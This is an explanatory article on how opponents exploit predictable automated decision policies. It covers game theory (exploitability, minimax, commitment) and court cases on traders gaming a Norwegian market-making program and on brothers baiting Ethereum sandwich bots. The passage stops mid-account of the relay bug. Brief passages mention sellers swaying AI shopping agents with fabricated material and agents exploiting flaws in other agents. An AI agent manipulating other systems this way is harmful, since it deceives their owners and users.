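# Exploitable predictability of fully automated decision policies

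## When can an opponent profit from a predictable decision policy?

Exploitable predictability is a weakness in a decision rule that lets an opponent who has worked out how the rule responds use that knowledge to gain at the owner's expense. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It matters because firms, armies and private users now hand decisions to software that acts without first getting human approval. Such software trades shares, sets online prices, drives cars and, in the form of AI agents (programs built on language models), carries out tasks for its users.

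### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A shop that always undercuts its cheapest rival by one cent has a policy, whether a clerk or a computer changes the prices. The policy is *fully automated* if its actions take effect without a person approving, changing or stopping them case by case, as when a program reads the rival's website and posts a new price overnight, with no staff involved. It is *frozen* if it does not change while in use, as when the program keeps undercutting by one cent through a month of losses. Some automated policies are not frozen, because the program keeps learning from its results, and a clerk can apply a frozen policy by hand.

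A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a ticket inspector might roll a die each morning to pick a tram line. Even passengers who know the exact odds don't know which line the inspector will pick that day.

The *best response* is the action or plan that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other side does. Against a friend who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best response is paper. *Exploitability* is how far a policy's payoff against a best-responding opponent falls below the most that any policy could guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write this shortfall for a single player as v* − v(π, b(π)), where v*, the value of the game, is the highest payoff a policy can guarantee, and v(π, b(π)) is the payoff of policy π when the opponent plays the best response b(π).

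In rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a round, choosing each move with probability one third guarantees an average of zero, so v* is zero. The friend who always plays rock loses a dollar every round to an opponent who plays paper, so the exploitability of that policy is one dollar. A friend who randomizes, but plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses less but can still be exploited. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average gain of 25 cents a round.

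Exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is for an opponent to find a winning strategy. In a chess example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best-responding opponent beats both every time. The first program is still clearly stronger, so Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the winning line.

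### Deterministic, predictable, transparent, exploitable

People often confuse four properties of decision policies. A policy is deterministic if the same situation always produces the same action. It is predictable if some observer can forecast what it will do, transparent if outsiders can inspect the rule, and exploitable if an opponent can use knowledge of it to profit at the owner's expense.

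A deterministic policy is not necessarily predictable. Suppose the shop's program sets each day's discount from a number x between 0 and 1, and each night replaces x with 4x(1 − x). This rule involves no randomness, but a rival who knows it and can read x only to two decimal places starts with a small error that roughly doubles each night, on average. The rival can forecast tomorrow's discount fairly well, but a forecast for a week ahead is little better than a guess. Systems this sensitive to tiny differences are called chaotic. They are one reason why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats determinism and predictability as logically unconnected for any finite predictor. Something similar can happen in machine learning, where small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output, according to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*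 (2025).

How predictable a policy is depends on who is trying to predict it. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting how language models will perform, defines a system's unpredictability as the smallest expected error that any predictor can achieve within a given budget of resources. A competitor with a year of price records and a team of analysts may be able to predict a pricing program's decisions even if its customers cannot.

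Explaining a system to people does not necessarily help them predict it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 200 people to predict the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and varied the explanations they received and the amount of randomness in the program. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how often people predicted it correctly. More randomness made their predictions worse without making the program feel any less predictable. The participants were users, not opponents looking for a weakness, so the study does not show what a determined opponent would learn from the same explanations. It does suggest that an owner's impression of how predictable a system is can't be relied on.

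Transparency can also be harmless. The University of Alberta has published the method behind Cepheus, along with open-source code. Cepheus plays heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) counts the game as essentially solved if someone could play the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without winning enough to show with 95% confidence that the policy was imperfect. To pass, a policy must lose less than a thousandth of the big blind, the basic unit of stakes, per hand. Cepheus met this standard with a policy that randomizes its actions, so an opponent who knows the probability of each action can still gain practically nothing.

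A policy without any randomness can be just as safe. If a chess program always gives the same reply to the same position, and that reply never turns a won or drawn position into a lost one, an opponent could memorise every move and still not beat it from an even start. Researchers have computed such policies for checkers and Connect Four, and these guarantee at least the result that perfect play allows.

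Predictability can also benefit the policy's owner. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that effective control over an autonomous system requires operators to be able to forecast what it will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it. A player can also sometimes earn more by committing to a strategy that the other side can see, and the most it can earn this way is its *Stackelberg value*. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) studies a different setting, in which a firm's algorithm judges people who may adapt to it, and identifies a broad set of conditions under which disclosing the algorithm benefits the firm.

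### What exploitation requires

The shop described earlier buys kettles at $8 and normally sells them at $10, and its pricing program has no lower limit. A rival lists a kettle at $5. The program drops the shop's price to $4.99, and the rival buys a hundred kettles, withdraws its own listing and resells the stock at $10. The shop has lost $301, and the rival stands to make $501.

To profit, the rival must first be able to observe the policy or probe it, which here takes only a few trial prices and some patience. It must also gain from what the shop loses. A driver who learns the timing of the traffic lights gets home sooner but takes nothing from the city, so the city has no reason to hide the pattern. The rival must also be able to act on what it learns. If the shop had limited each customer to one kettle, the rival could have understood the policy and still bought only one. Finally, the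 rival must act before the owner changes the policy. If the manager had first set a minimum price of $10, the normal price, the program would have been just as predictable, but the rival would have paid $10 for kettles that resell at $10 and earned nothing.

Profiting from a decision policy is harder than the existence of a fixed rule suggests. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) studies how people "game" algorithms that judge them, for instance for credit or employment. These algorithms rely on proxies for qualities they cannot measure directly, such as fitness tracker readings for health. Someone who straps the tracker to a dog is gaming the algorithm, whereas someone who takes up exercise is not, because exercise changes their health as well as the reading. Bambauer and Zarsky add that gaming takes information, time, effort and resources, so some people are far better placed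 to do it than others.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Whether they can depends on how closely the algorithm's proxies track what the decision should be based on, how easily people can change those proxies, and whether the changes lead to mistaken decisions. Their argument concerns people whom an algorithm judges, many of whom get one attempt and have little money to spend on it. It may not extend to a trading firm or an army that meets the same policy thousands of times.

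Repeated play helps an opponent most when the policy is frozen. Timbers and colleagues explain that a two-player game becomes a one-player problem once one player's policy stops changing. The opponent no longer has to reason about an adversary who adapts, and can use standard trial-and-error learning to find a profitable strategy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this approach being used against Solly, an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Solly had learned by playing against a constantly changing version of itself. Its challengers had the easier task of training against a fixed snapshot of Solly, and a compact neural network was enough for that. In a small three-player version of the game, the challengers won less against more advanced snapshots, but they still made about 0.25 units a round.

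### Anticipating, steering and deceiving

The simplest way to profit is to anticipate the policy's next action. If the shop's program reprices only at midnight, a rival who cuts its own price a minute later will be the cheapest seller for the rest of the day. The rival gains this advantage through timing alone, without changing what the program does.

Steering means feeding the policy events chosen for the reaction they will trigger. In the kettle example, the rival's $5 offer was genuine and the program read it correctly, but the rival made it only to move the shop's price. Scharre calls the exploitation of predictable behaviour, whether by anticipation or by steering, "behavioral hacking", and lists it separately from breaking into a system and from sending it false data. Software agents may come to do this to one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "policy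 exploitation" when one agent finds a flaw in its counterparty and builds a strategy around it, and expects this to be most workable where one agent is much more capable than the other.

Deception involves giving the policy false inputs. The rival might put up a web page showing a price at which nobody can buy. The rule then works as designed, but on false information. Researchers call a signal, object or text designed to cause such errors an *adversarial input*. Deception still depends on predictability, because the rival has to know which false input will produce the action it wants.

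In practice, steering a policy can be hard to separate from deceiving it. Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish altered conduct, such as buying carrots one never eats, from altered input, such as misreporting income on a tax return, but concede that the tracker on the dog could count as either. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes a similar borderline case, in which sellers could use fabricated material to sway AI shopping agents by exploiting the agents' normal, well-behaved conduct. The distinction is still useful because better sensors or fact-checking may stop an opponent from influencing a policy with a false price, but not with a real one.

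### How much the owner delegates

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator directs everything, while the observer can only watch and switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design choice separate from capability, so a designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step or let a crude one run unattended.

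Whether an opponent can exploit an automated policy depends on whether anyone can interrupt it. A human is "in the loop" when the software only advises, or proposes an action and waits for approval. A human is "on the loop" when the software acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. A human is "out of the loop" when they cannot step in before the action has had its effect. Scharre's example of this last case is a thermostat in an empty house, whose owners discover how it behaved when they return.

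A human override may not work in practice. Scharre points out that a supervisor needs time to notice a problem and decide how to respond, and the damage grows in the meantime. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI by the advocacy group ARI, makes the stronger claim that the speed of machines and people's habit of trusting them turn supervision into rubber-stamping. That is too sweeping for slow decisions, where a manager has time to notice a strange price and correct it. But when an opponent can finish before anyone reacts, a policy with an override is effectively fully automated.

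People also decide where and when to use a policy. Deveraux (2026), writing about autonomous weapons for the US Army War College, urges policymakers to consider human judgment throughout the process, not just what an operator can do once the weapon is active. *Human discretion* is a person's power to depart from the rule in a particular case by overriding, pausing or replacing the policy, and people can exercise it within seconds or over months.

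Bambauer and Zarsky offer a reason to think that fully delegating decisions to a machine makes an actor easier to exploit. Machine decisions, they argue, are more rigid and consistent than human ones, and so more open to systematic gaming. A human decision depends on who makes it and when, while a program at any given moment applies one model to everybody. On this view, full delegation gives up the unpredictability that human discretion supplies. But they insist that people also judge by rules and proxies, sometimes without being aware of them.

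Scharre's case for keeping people involved rests on their judgment. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as an enemy trick. That refusal is valuable, but any enemy would expect it. Good judgment can protect an actor without making the actor harder to predict, so examples of sensible human intervention do not by themselves support the claim about unpredictability. Supporting that claim would require evidence that opponents find people's departures from the rule hard to foresee, and that a program drawing random numbers could not supply the same variation.

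## When does being predictable cost a player, and when does it help?

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. If the coins show the same side, one player, the matcher, wins a dollar from the other, the mismatcher. If they differ, the mismatcher wins a dollar from the matcher. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

### The price of a bias

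Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability p, and the matcher knows p. If p is above one half, the matcher does best by always showing heads. The matcher then wins a dollar with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of 2p − 1. If p is below one half, the matcher shows tails and gains 1 − 2p on average. Either way, the mismatcher loses an average of |2p − 1| dollars a round, which is 20 cents at p = 0.6 and 2 cents at p = 0.51.

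A matcher who doesn't know p has to estimate it by watching. After n rounds, the observed share of heads typically differs from p by about 0.5/√n, the standard error. If p is 0.6, its distance from an even split is 0.1, which equals two standard errors after about 100 rounds. If p is 0.51, this takes about 10,000 rounds. A bias one tenth the size therefore takes a hundred times as long to detect, and the matcher gains a tenth as much per round from exploiting it. A small bias hardly matters in a policy that meets each opponent a few dozen times, but it may matter in a program that acts thousands of times a day.

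The matcher can start to profit long before being sure, though. Copying the mismatcher's previous coin produces a match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which earns an average of four cents a round from the second round on.

A mismatcher who shows heads half the time can still be exploited if the choices follow a pattern. One who alternates heads and tails, for example, loses a dollar a round to any matcher who notices. To be safe, the mismatcher must be equally likely to show heads or tails in the next round, whatever the matcher has seen so far.

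### The minimax theorem

A mismatcher who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average against every opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of actions has a strategy that is safe in this sense. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, states this *minimax theorem* as an equation:

max over σ₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(σ₁, s₂) = min over σ₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂)

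Here u₁ is player 1's average payoff, σ₁ and σ₂ are mixed strategies, and s₁ and s₂ are single actions. The left side is the most player 1 can guarantee by announcing odds first and letting player 2 choose the most damaging reply. The right side is what player 1 gets when player 2 announces first. The two sides are equal, and both give the value of the game, which is v* in the definition of exploitability. So a player who chooses the right odds loses nothing by publishing them. The order does matter when players don't randomise. In matching pennies, for example, whoever has to reveal a coin first loses a dollar.

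A policy that randomises with the wrong odds can still be badly exploited, and the right odds depend on the stakes. Suppose the matcher now collects $3 when both coins show heads and $1 when both show tails, and pays $2 when they differ. If the mismatcher uses a fair coin, a matcher who always shows heads will win $3 half the time and pay $2 the other half, for an average gain of 50 cents a round. The mismatcher should instead show heads three times in eight. Showing heads then earns the matcher 3/8 × 3 − 5/8 × 2 = −1/8, and showing tails earns 5/8 × 1 − 3/8 × 2 = −1/8. Either way, the mismatcher gains an average of 12.5 cents a round. The exploitability of the fair coin is the difference between this gain and the 50-cent loss, or 62.5 cents a round.

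Playing the safe odds gives up profit from weak opponents. In the original game, a matcher who flips a fair coin only breaks even against someone who always shows heads, while a matcher who always shows heads wins a dollar a round. Against a mismatcher who shows heads 60% of the time, a matcher who shows heads 75% of the time gains an average of (2 × 0.6 − 1)(2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.1, or ten cents a round. But if the mismatcher was faking that bias and switches to always showing tails, the matcher can lose an average of 50 cents a round.

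### Public odds, secret draws

The guarantee fails if the opponent can predict the result of each draw as well as the odds. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. An opponent who inspects the robot and learns only these odds gains nothing, but one who can also predict its random number generator wins every game.

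The timing of the randomising also matters. If the owner picks at random among three robots, one of which always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, either kind of inspection reveals the chosen robot's next move. Similarly, if a company draws lots once a year to decide which of three deterministic programs to install, people may be unable to predict the draw, but anyone who has studied the installed program can forecast its decisions for the rest of the year.

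### When commitment pays

In zero-sum games, being predictable is at best harmless to a player, but in other games it can help. Suppose a teacher decides whether to give a quiz, and a student decides whether to study for one. The teacher's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Student doesn't study (Left) | Student studies (Right) |
|---|---|---|
| No quiz (Up) | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Quiz (Down) | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

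The teacher gains 2 if the student studies and loses 1 by marking a quiz. The student wants to avoid failing a quiz or studying when there isn't one.

If both decide at the same time, the teacher is better off without a quiz whatever the student does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the student studies and 2 instead of 1 if not. The student can work this out and doesn't study, so the teacher gets 2. These choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

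If the teacher can commit, visibly and irrevocably, to a quiz in every lesson, the student studies and the teacher gets 3. The teacher can do better still by committing to a quiz with probability q. Studying then gives the student q on average and not studying gives 1 − q, so the student studies whenever q is above one half. The teacher then gets 4 − q on average, which is 3.49 at q = 0.51. At exactly one half the student is indifferent, and if the student breaks the tie in the teacher's favour, the teacher gets 3.5, which is the teacher's Stackelberg value.

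The student knows the odds but must not know which lessons will have a quiz. If the teacher tossed the coin in public before the student decided, the student would study only for the lessons with quizzes. The teacher would then average (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, less than by giving a quiz in every lesson. Conitzer notes that, in general, a player gains nothing by randomising over commitments that the other side sees one at a time.

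The teacher gains by being predictable, but the student's average payoff falls from 1 without commitment to 0.5 under the half-and-half policy.

### Binding oneself

Merely promising quizzes would not work, because once the student has studied, the teacher can skip the quiz and get 4 instead of 3. A student who foresees this won't study. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain bargaining power by giving up their freedom to act. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its threat to stand and fight becomes believable. Conitzer reports Schelling's worry that theorists who just add commitment to a game as one more move leave out the interesting part, which is how players make their commitments binding.

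Full automation is one way for the teacher to commit to giving quizzes. If software sets them and the teacher cannot cancel them, the teacher is no longer tempted to skip one. An override restores that temptation, and if students expect the teacher to use it, they will stop studying and the teacher's payoff will fall to 2. Human discretion therefore hurts the teacher in this game, although it could help a player in matching pennies whose opponent had discovered a bias.

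*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a player need not lose by committing first in a two-player game if this leader can commit to any probabilities over its actions and the follower sees them and chooses a best reply. The leader's equilibrium payoffs are then, as a set, at least as high as those in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. Conitzer explains that the leader can always commit to the probabilities from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium reply is still a best response to them. If several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader can often break the tie by shifting the probabilities slightly.

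The result depends on the leader being free to randomise. A player who must visibly commit to a single action in rock-paper-scissors loses every round. The result also does not establish how much the leader gains, which varies from game to game and is zero in zero-sum games.

### When the other side sees only a sample

People rarely see a policy's exact odds. More often they estimate them by watching what the policy does for a while. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees N of the leader's past actions and treats the observed frequencies as the true odds.

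If the teacher gives a quiz in each lesson with probability 1/2, a student who has seen an odd number of lessons will have seen quizzes in a minority of them half the time, and will then decide not to study. In those cases the teacher averages 1.5 instead of 3.5, which brings the overall average to 2.5. A longer record doesn't help, because the count is still as likely to fall below half as above. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the leader's payoff from the best commitment stays below the Stackelberg value, even as the number of observations N grows without limit, in all games where the leader has two actions, the best commitment mixes them, and the leader's payoff jumps at exactly those odds.

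Their remedy is to move the commitment slightly inside the range where the follower clearly prefers the desired reply. The teacher should be more predictable when the student has seen fewer lessons. If the teacher gives quizzes 60% of the time and the student has seen 100 lessons, the chance that fewer than 50 had a quiz is under 2%, and the teacher averages almost 3.4. If the student has seen only 25 lessons, 60% is too close to the edge of the range and yields about 3.1, while 70% yields about 3.3. If the student has seen only one lesson, they study only if it had a quiz, so the teacher's average is 2 + q and the best policy is a quiz every time.

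Muthukumar and Sahai also tested the remedy on randomly generated games in which a defender guards one of five targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. On average, the adjusted commitments did much better than the textbook ones, even when the attacker had seen a great many of the defender's choices. The adjusted commitments' shortfall from the Stackelberg value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of choices the attacker had seen.

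In zero-sum games, a follower's imprecise knowledge of the leader's strategy can help the leader but never hurt it. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, a leader who chooses between two actions with equal probability can guarantee an average payoff of 1/2. A follower who has seen only one action assumes that the leader always takes it. Half the time, the follower's reply then gives the leader 1, which raises the leader's average to 3/4. This advantage shrinks exponentially as the follower sees more actions. The difficulty of telling 60% from 50% therefore protects a mismatcher with a slight bias, but hurts a teacher who needs the student to notice that quizzes are more likely than not.

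### Followers who err or pretend

The follower may also miss the best reply through carelessness or miscalculation. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, warn that even a slightly suboptimal reply can sharply reduce the leader's payoff. They propose that the leader assume the follower will pick the reply that hurts the leader most among all those within a small margin δ of the follower's best, and choose the commitment that does best under that assumption. If δ is small and a mild technical condition holds, the leader then loses only an amount proportional to δ. In the quiz game with a margin of 0.1, the teacher gives quizzes 55% of the time and gets 3.45 instead of 3.5.

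A follower who pretends to have different preferences is harder to guard against. The teacher chose the odds of a quiz by working out what the student wants. If the student acts like someone who never studies, whatever the odds, the teacher's best policy is to give no quizzes. The teacher then gets 2, and the student gets 1 instead of 0.5. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier proof that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least the maximin payoff, which is the most the leader could guarantee against a hostile opponent. The teacher's maximin payoff in the quiz game is 2, so the student's pretence can remove all of the teacher's benefit from commitment.

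Chen and colleagues show that the follower can learn which false preferences benefit it most without knowing the leader's payoffs in advance. It reports different preferences and watches how the leader's commitment changes, and the number of trials it needs grows only moderately with the size of the game. This requires a leader who takes each report at face value, as an online platform might if one user opened many accounts. An owner whose policy adjusts to each customer has more reason to worry about this than one who publishes the same terms for everybody.

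### Predictability and trust

Sometimes both sides want the policy to be predictable. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which will earn a profit of $40,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each get $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps Alice's $100,000. Since defecting pays Bob more, Alice should refuse.

Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to inspect the robot. If she learns exactly what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which she sometimes lends and both she and Bob gain on average. If she learns only the odds that it will cooperate, Bob will be tempted to lower them. Alice would still lend to a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob can lower the odds to five in six, where her expected profit from the loan is zero. Inspection then costs her $2,000 and earns her nothing, so she stops inspecting. Bob then has no reason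 to send a robot that cooperates, so Alice refuses to lend, as she did before inspection was possible.

Cooperation becomes possible again if Alice can also lend on safer terms without the robot knowing. Suppose these terms earn each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and cost Alice only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers the safer loan, which is worth less to Bob, so he has a reason not to let the rate fall below that. At 88%, the full loan earns Alice nearly $5,900 on average, which more than covers the inspection. Bob will still occasionally send a robot that always defects, but both sides gain if inspection is cheap enough.

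Even between partners, some random choices should stay secret. If Bob has to protect his share with a random password, and Alice can foresee every random choice the robot makes, she can steal the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her.

### Applying this to a policy

An owner can start to judge whether predictability is a weakness by asking how opposed the two sides' interests are, and what the other side would do for its own benefit if it knew the policy perfectly. A student who knows the quiz policy studies, which is what the teacher wanted. But a matcher who knows the mismatcher's next coin wins the dollar. The same policy can face both kinds of audience. For example, the kettle shop may want customers, but not rivals, to count on its low prices.

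The owner should then ask whether the policy is allowed to randomise. If it is, and the players' interests are opposed, the owner can publish the odds, provided they are the right ones and the draws stay secret. Some policies are not allowed to randomise, because customers, courts or safety engineers would object to decisions made by chance. The owner of such a policy should work out what its best fixed action earns against an opponent who anticipates it. A ban on randomising costs the owner a dollar a round in matching pennies, but it does no harm in checkers, where a fixed policy can be perfectly safe. The ban may also do little harm where interests partly coincide. A teacher who has to follow a fixed rule can still get a payoff of 3 by giving a quiz in every lesson, compared with at most 3.5 with secret draws.

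## Have traders profited from learning how trading programs react?

Traders have profited this way in at least two cases that went to criminal court. In Norway, two day traders noticed that a program quoting share prices reacted as strongly to tiny purchases as to large ones. On Ethereum, a public network for trading cryptocurrency, two brothers lured trading bots into buying coins that soon became nearly worthless. All four men were eventually cleared. The Norwegian case is a clearer test of whether predictability alone can be exploited, because the brothers on Ethereum also needed a bug in other people's software.

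### The day traders and Timber Hill

A *market maker* offers both to buy and to sell the same share throughout the day. It earns the spread, which is the difference between its buying price and its slightly higher selling price. Timber Hill, a unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers, did this on the Oslo stock exchange with a program that set its prices and quantities. From November 2007 to March 2008, two men trading through online brokers, named in Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, made money by exploiting how the program set them. They didn't know each other, and each found the weakness on his own.

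The fullest account is the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). Timber Hill's program raised both its buying and its selling price whenever someone bought from it, and lowered both whenever someone sold to it. It did this however few shares changed hands, even if most of its offer was still unsold. A market maker has good reason to raise its prices after a large purchase, since the buyer may know something about the company, but a purchase of a few shares is hardly evidence of anything.

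The scheme had three phases. First, the trader bought a fairly large block of shares at Timber Hill's normal selling price. The trade confirmation showed who the seller was, and the program raised its prices. Second, the trader bought a few shares at the new price, fewer than the program was offering. The program withdrew the rest of that offer and raised its prices again, and the trader repeated these small purchases until the program's buying price was high enough. Third, the trader sold all the shares back to the program. The men also ran the scheme in reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back cheaply.

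### A worked example

Suppose a program starts by buying at 99 kroner and selling at 101, and raises both prices by 1 krone each time someone buys from it, whatever the size of the trade. These numbers are invented, but the sequence follows the three phases.

| Trader's order | Program then buys at | Program then sells at |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 99 | 101 |
| Buy 1,000 shares at 101 | 100 | 102 |
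| Buy 10 at 102 | 101 | 103 |
| Buy 10 at 103 | 102 | 104 |
| Buy 10 at 104 | 103 | 105 |
| Buy 10 at 105 | 104 | 106 |

The trader has paid 105,140 kroner for 1,040 shares. Selling them all at 104 brings in 108,160 kroner, for a profit of 3,020. The 40 shares from the small purchases contribute only 20 kroner of this, but buying them raises the price at which the program will buy back the first thousand shares.

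The real program also lowered its prices as the traders sold, so the last shares sold for less than the first. Suppose the invented program bids for only 260 shares at a time and lowers both prices by 1 krone after each sale. The trader then sells four lots at 104, 103, 102 and 101, and the profit falls to 1,460 kroner. The trader still makes money because buying just 10 shares can raise the price one step, while the price drops one step only after the trader sells 260.

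Timber Hill's mistake was to ignore the size of each trade. A program that moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded would be just as predictable, but this scheme wouldn't work against it. Its prices would fall as far during the sale as they had risen during the purchases, so the trader would lose the 2-kroner spread on every share.

### What the scheme earned

The traders needed shares that few other people were trading, because other people's orders could disturb the pattern. They chose Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B, and usually finished the whole sequence within a few minutes. They sometimes lost money, but before brokers' fees one made 243,000 kroner over 42 episodes (about 5,800 an episode) and the other made 156,442 kroner over 30 (about 5,200 an episode).

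These sums are modest, but the men needed no inside information or special access to earn them. They worked out the rule by watching orders and trades. Two people did so independently, which suggests that the pattern wasn't especially hard to find. But court cases involve only people who attract attention, so they can't show how common such schemes are.

The exchange's surveillance system repeatedly raised alarms while the scheme was running, and in February 2008 the surveillance department assigned someone to the case. On 14 March, trading in Odfjell B became so volatile that the head of the department halted it. Timber Hill eventually stopped adjusting its prices in this way, but by then the traders had repeated the scheme for months.

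### Was it market manipulation?

In October 2010, Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. The prosecution appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

The justices agreed that the scheme fitted the wording of the ban on manipulation, because the small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand and produced artificial prices. Justice Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, distinguished this from ordinary short-term speculation. Speculators try to profit from price swings, but these traders bought shares in the second phase to create one. It made no difference that the trades were real and that the men could lose money on them. The artificial price did not have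 to last, either. Webster cited a 2011 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in a case where a trader had held a price artificially low for one second.

The disagreement was over an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that fits the words of a ban but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Webster thought the exception applied. The men had traded openly and given no false information, and the price changes resulted from how Timber Hill had programmed its software. Expert witnesses and many market participants regarded the method as acceptable. The method had also removed a market inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped its irrational price adjustments.

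Webster also saw little potential for harm to the market. The men were small traders, and they mostly bought less than the program was offering. If they had bought everything available at the best price, others might have concluded that the share was too cheap. The experts thought other traders had not taken the purchases as a sign that the price should change, and the effect on prices was brief.

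Webster's argument about automation applies well beyond this case. A firm may reasonably choose an imperfect program, knowing that others will sometimes profit from its pattern, if a better one would cost more than it saves. The two men's gross gains were just under 400,000 kroner. If nobody else was exploiting the program, a redesign that cost more than this would not have paid for itself over those months. Webster was making a general point about trading firms, not describing a decision by Timber Hill. But if firms can treat such losses as a cost of automating, it is harder to justify punishing investors who adapt to the program. Even so, she reached her conclusion with doubt, and accepted that the men had clearly meant to manipulate the price and had no worthy purpose.

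Justice Tønder, joined by Justice Tjomsland, would have convicted the men. Tønder found no legitimate reason for the trades, because the men had created artificial prices only to profit from them. They could have reported the weakness to the financial regulator and asked whether they were allowed to keep using it, but they exploited it until they were caught. Tønder did not consider the experts' tolerance of the practice decisive, because the regulator had never approved it. The small sums did not help their case either, because the men had traded as a business, over dozens of episodes.

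The defence had argued that the men merely took advantage of a poor trader, which is legal. Tønder replied that a human who traded like the program would soon notice the repeated losses and stop. A faulty program carries on until the people responsible for it notice, so the traders could keep creating artificial prices for months. This weakness of a frozen policy supports Tønder's claim that a faulty program differs from a foolish human. It also counts against Timber Hill, which was well placed to spot its losses and whose staff could have limited them by correcting the program sooner.

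Tønder was right to question how open the scheme was. Anyone could see the trades, but Webster acknowledged that it took a trained eye to recognise what was happening, partly because other traders couldn't tell that one person was behind all the trades. The evidence of wider harm is weaker. The head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR Markets contacted the exchange several times, and price swings in one of the shares affected the bank's derivatives, but the prosecution did not show that anyone except Timber Hill had lost money.

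### Baiting the Ethereum bots

On Ethereum, computers called *validators* take turns adding the next block, or batch, of transactions to the public record. Traders can often see other people's orders before they go through, and some profit from them with *sandwich bots*. Protos' *US indicts Ethereum validators for exploiting MEV trader* describes how such a bot buys just before someone else's order and sells just after it.

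Suppose a coin costs $1.00 and a user is about to buy a large amount. A bot buys first, pushing the price to $1.05, and the user's purchase then takes it to $1.10. The bot sells, and the price falls back to about $1.05. The bot paid an average of about $1.025 and sold at an average of about $1.075, a gain of about five cents a coin. It sends all three transactions as a bundle in a fixed order, because it would be left holding the coins if the last two failed.

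CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024) describes an indictment accusing Anton and James Peraire-Bueno of turning this strategy against the bots. According to the indictment, the brothers set up 16 validators, picked out three traders who ran such bots, and used bait transactions to learn how the bots traded.

In April 2023, the brothers placed eight bait orders. According to Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*, the bots responded with eight bundles, spending about $25 million in stablecoins (coins designed to hold a steady value) on coins that few people traded. One of the brothers' validators was due to add the block containing these bundles.

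A validator is not supposed to be able to exploit this position. Many validators use open-source software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialised firms assemble blocks for them. An intermediary, the relay, shows the validator only a header summarising the block, then releases the contents once the validator has signed the header. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that the brothers' validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay released the contents without checking those fields.

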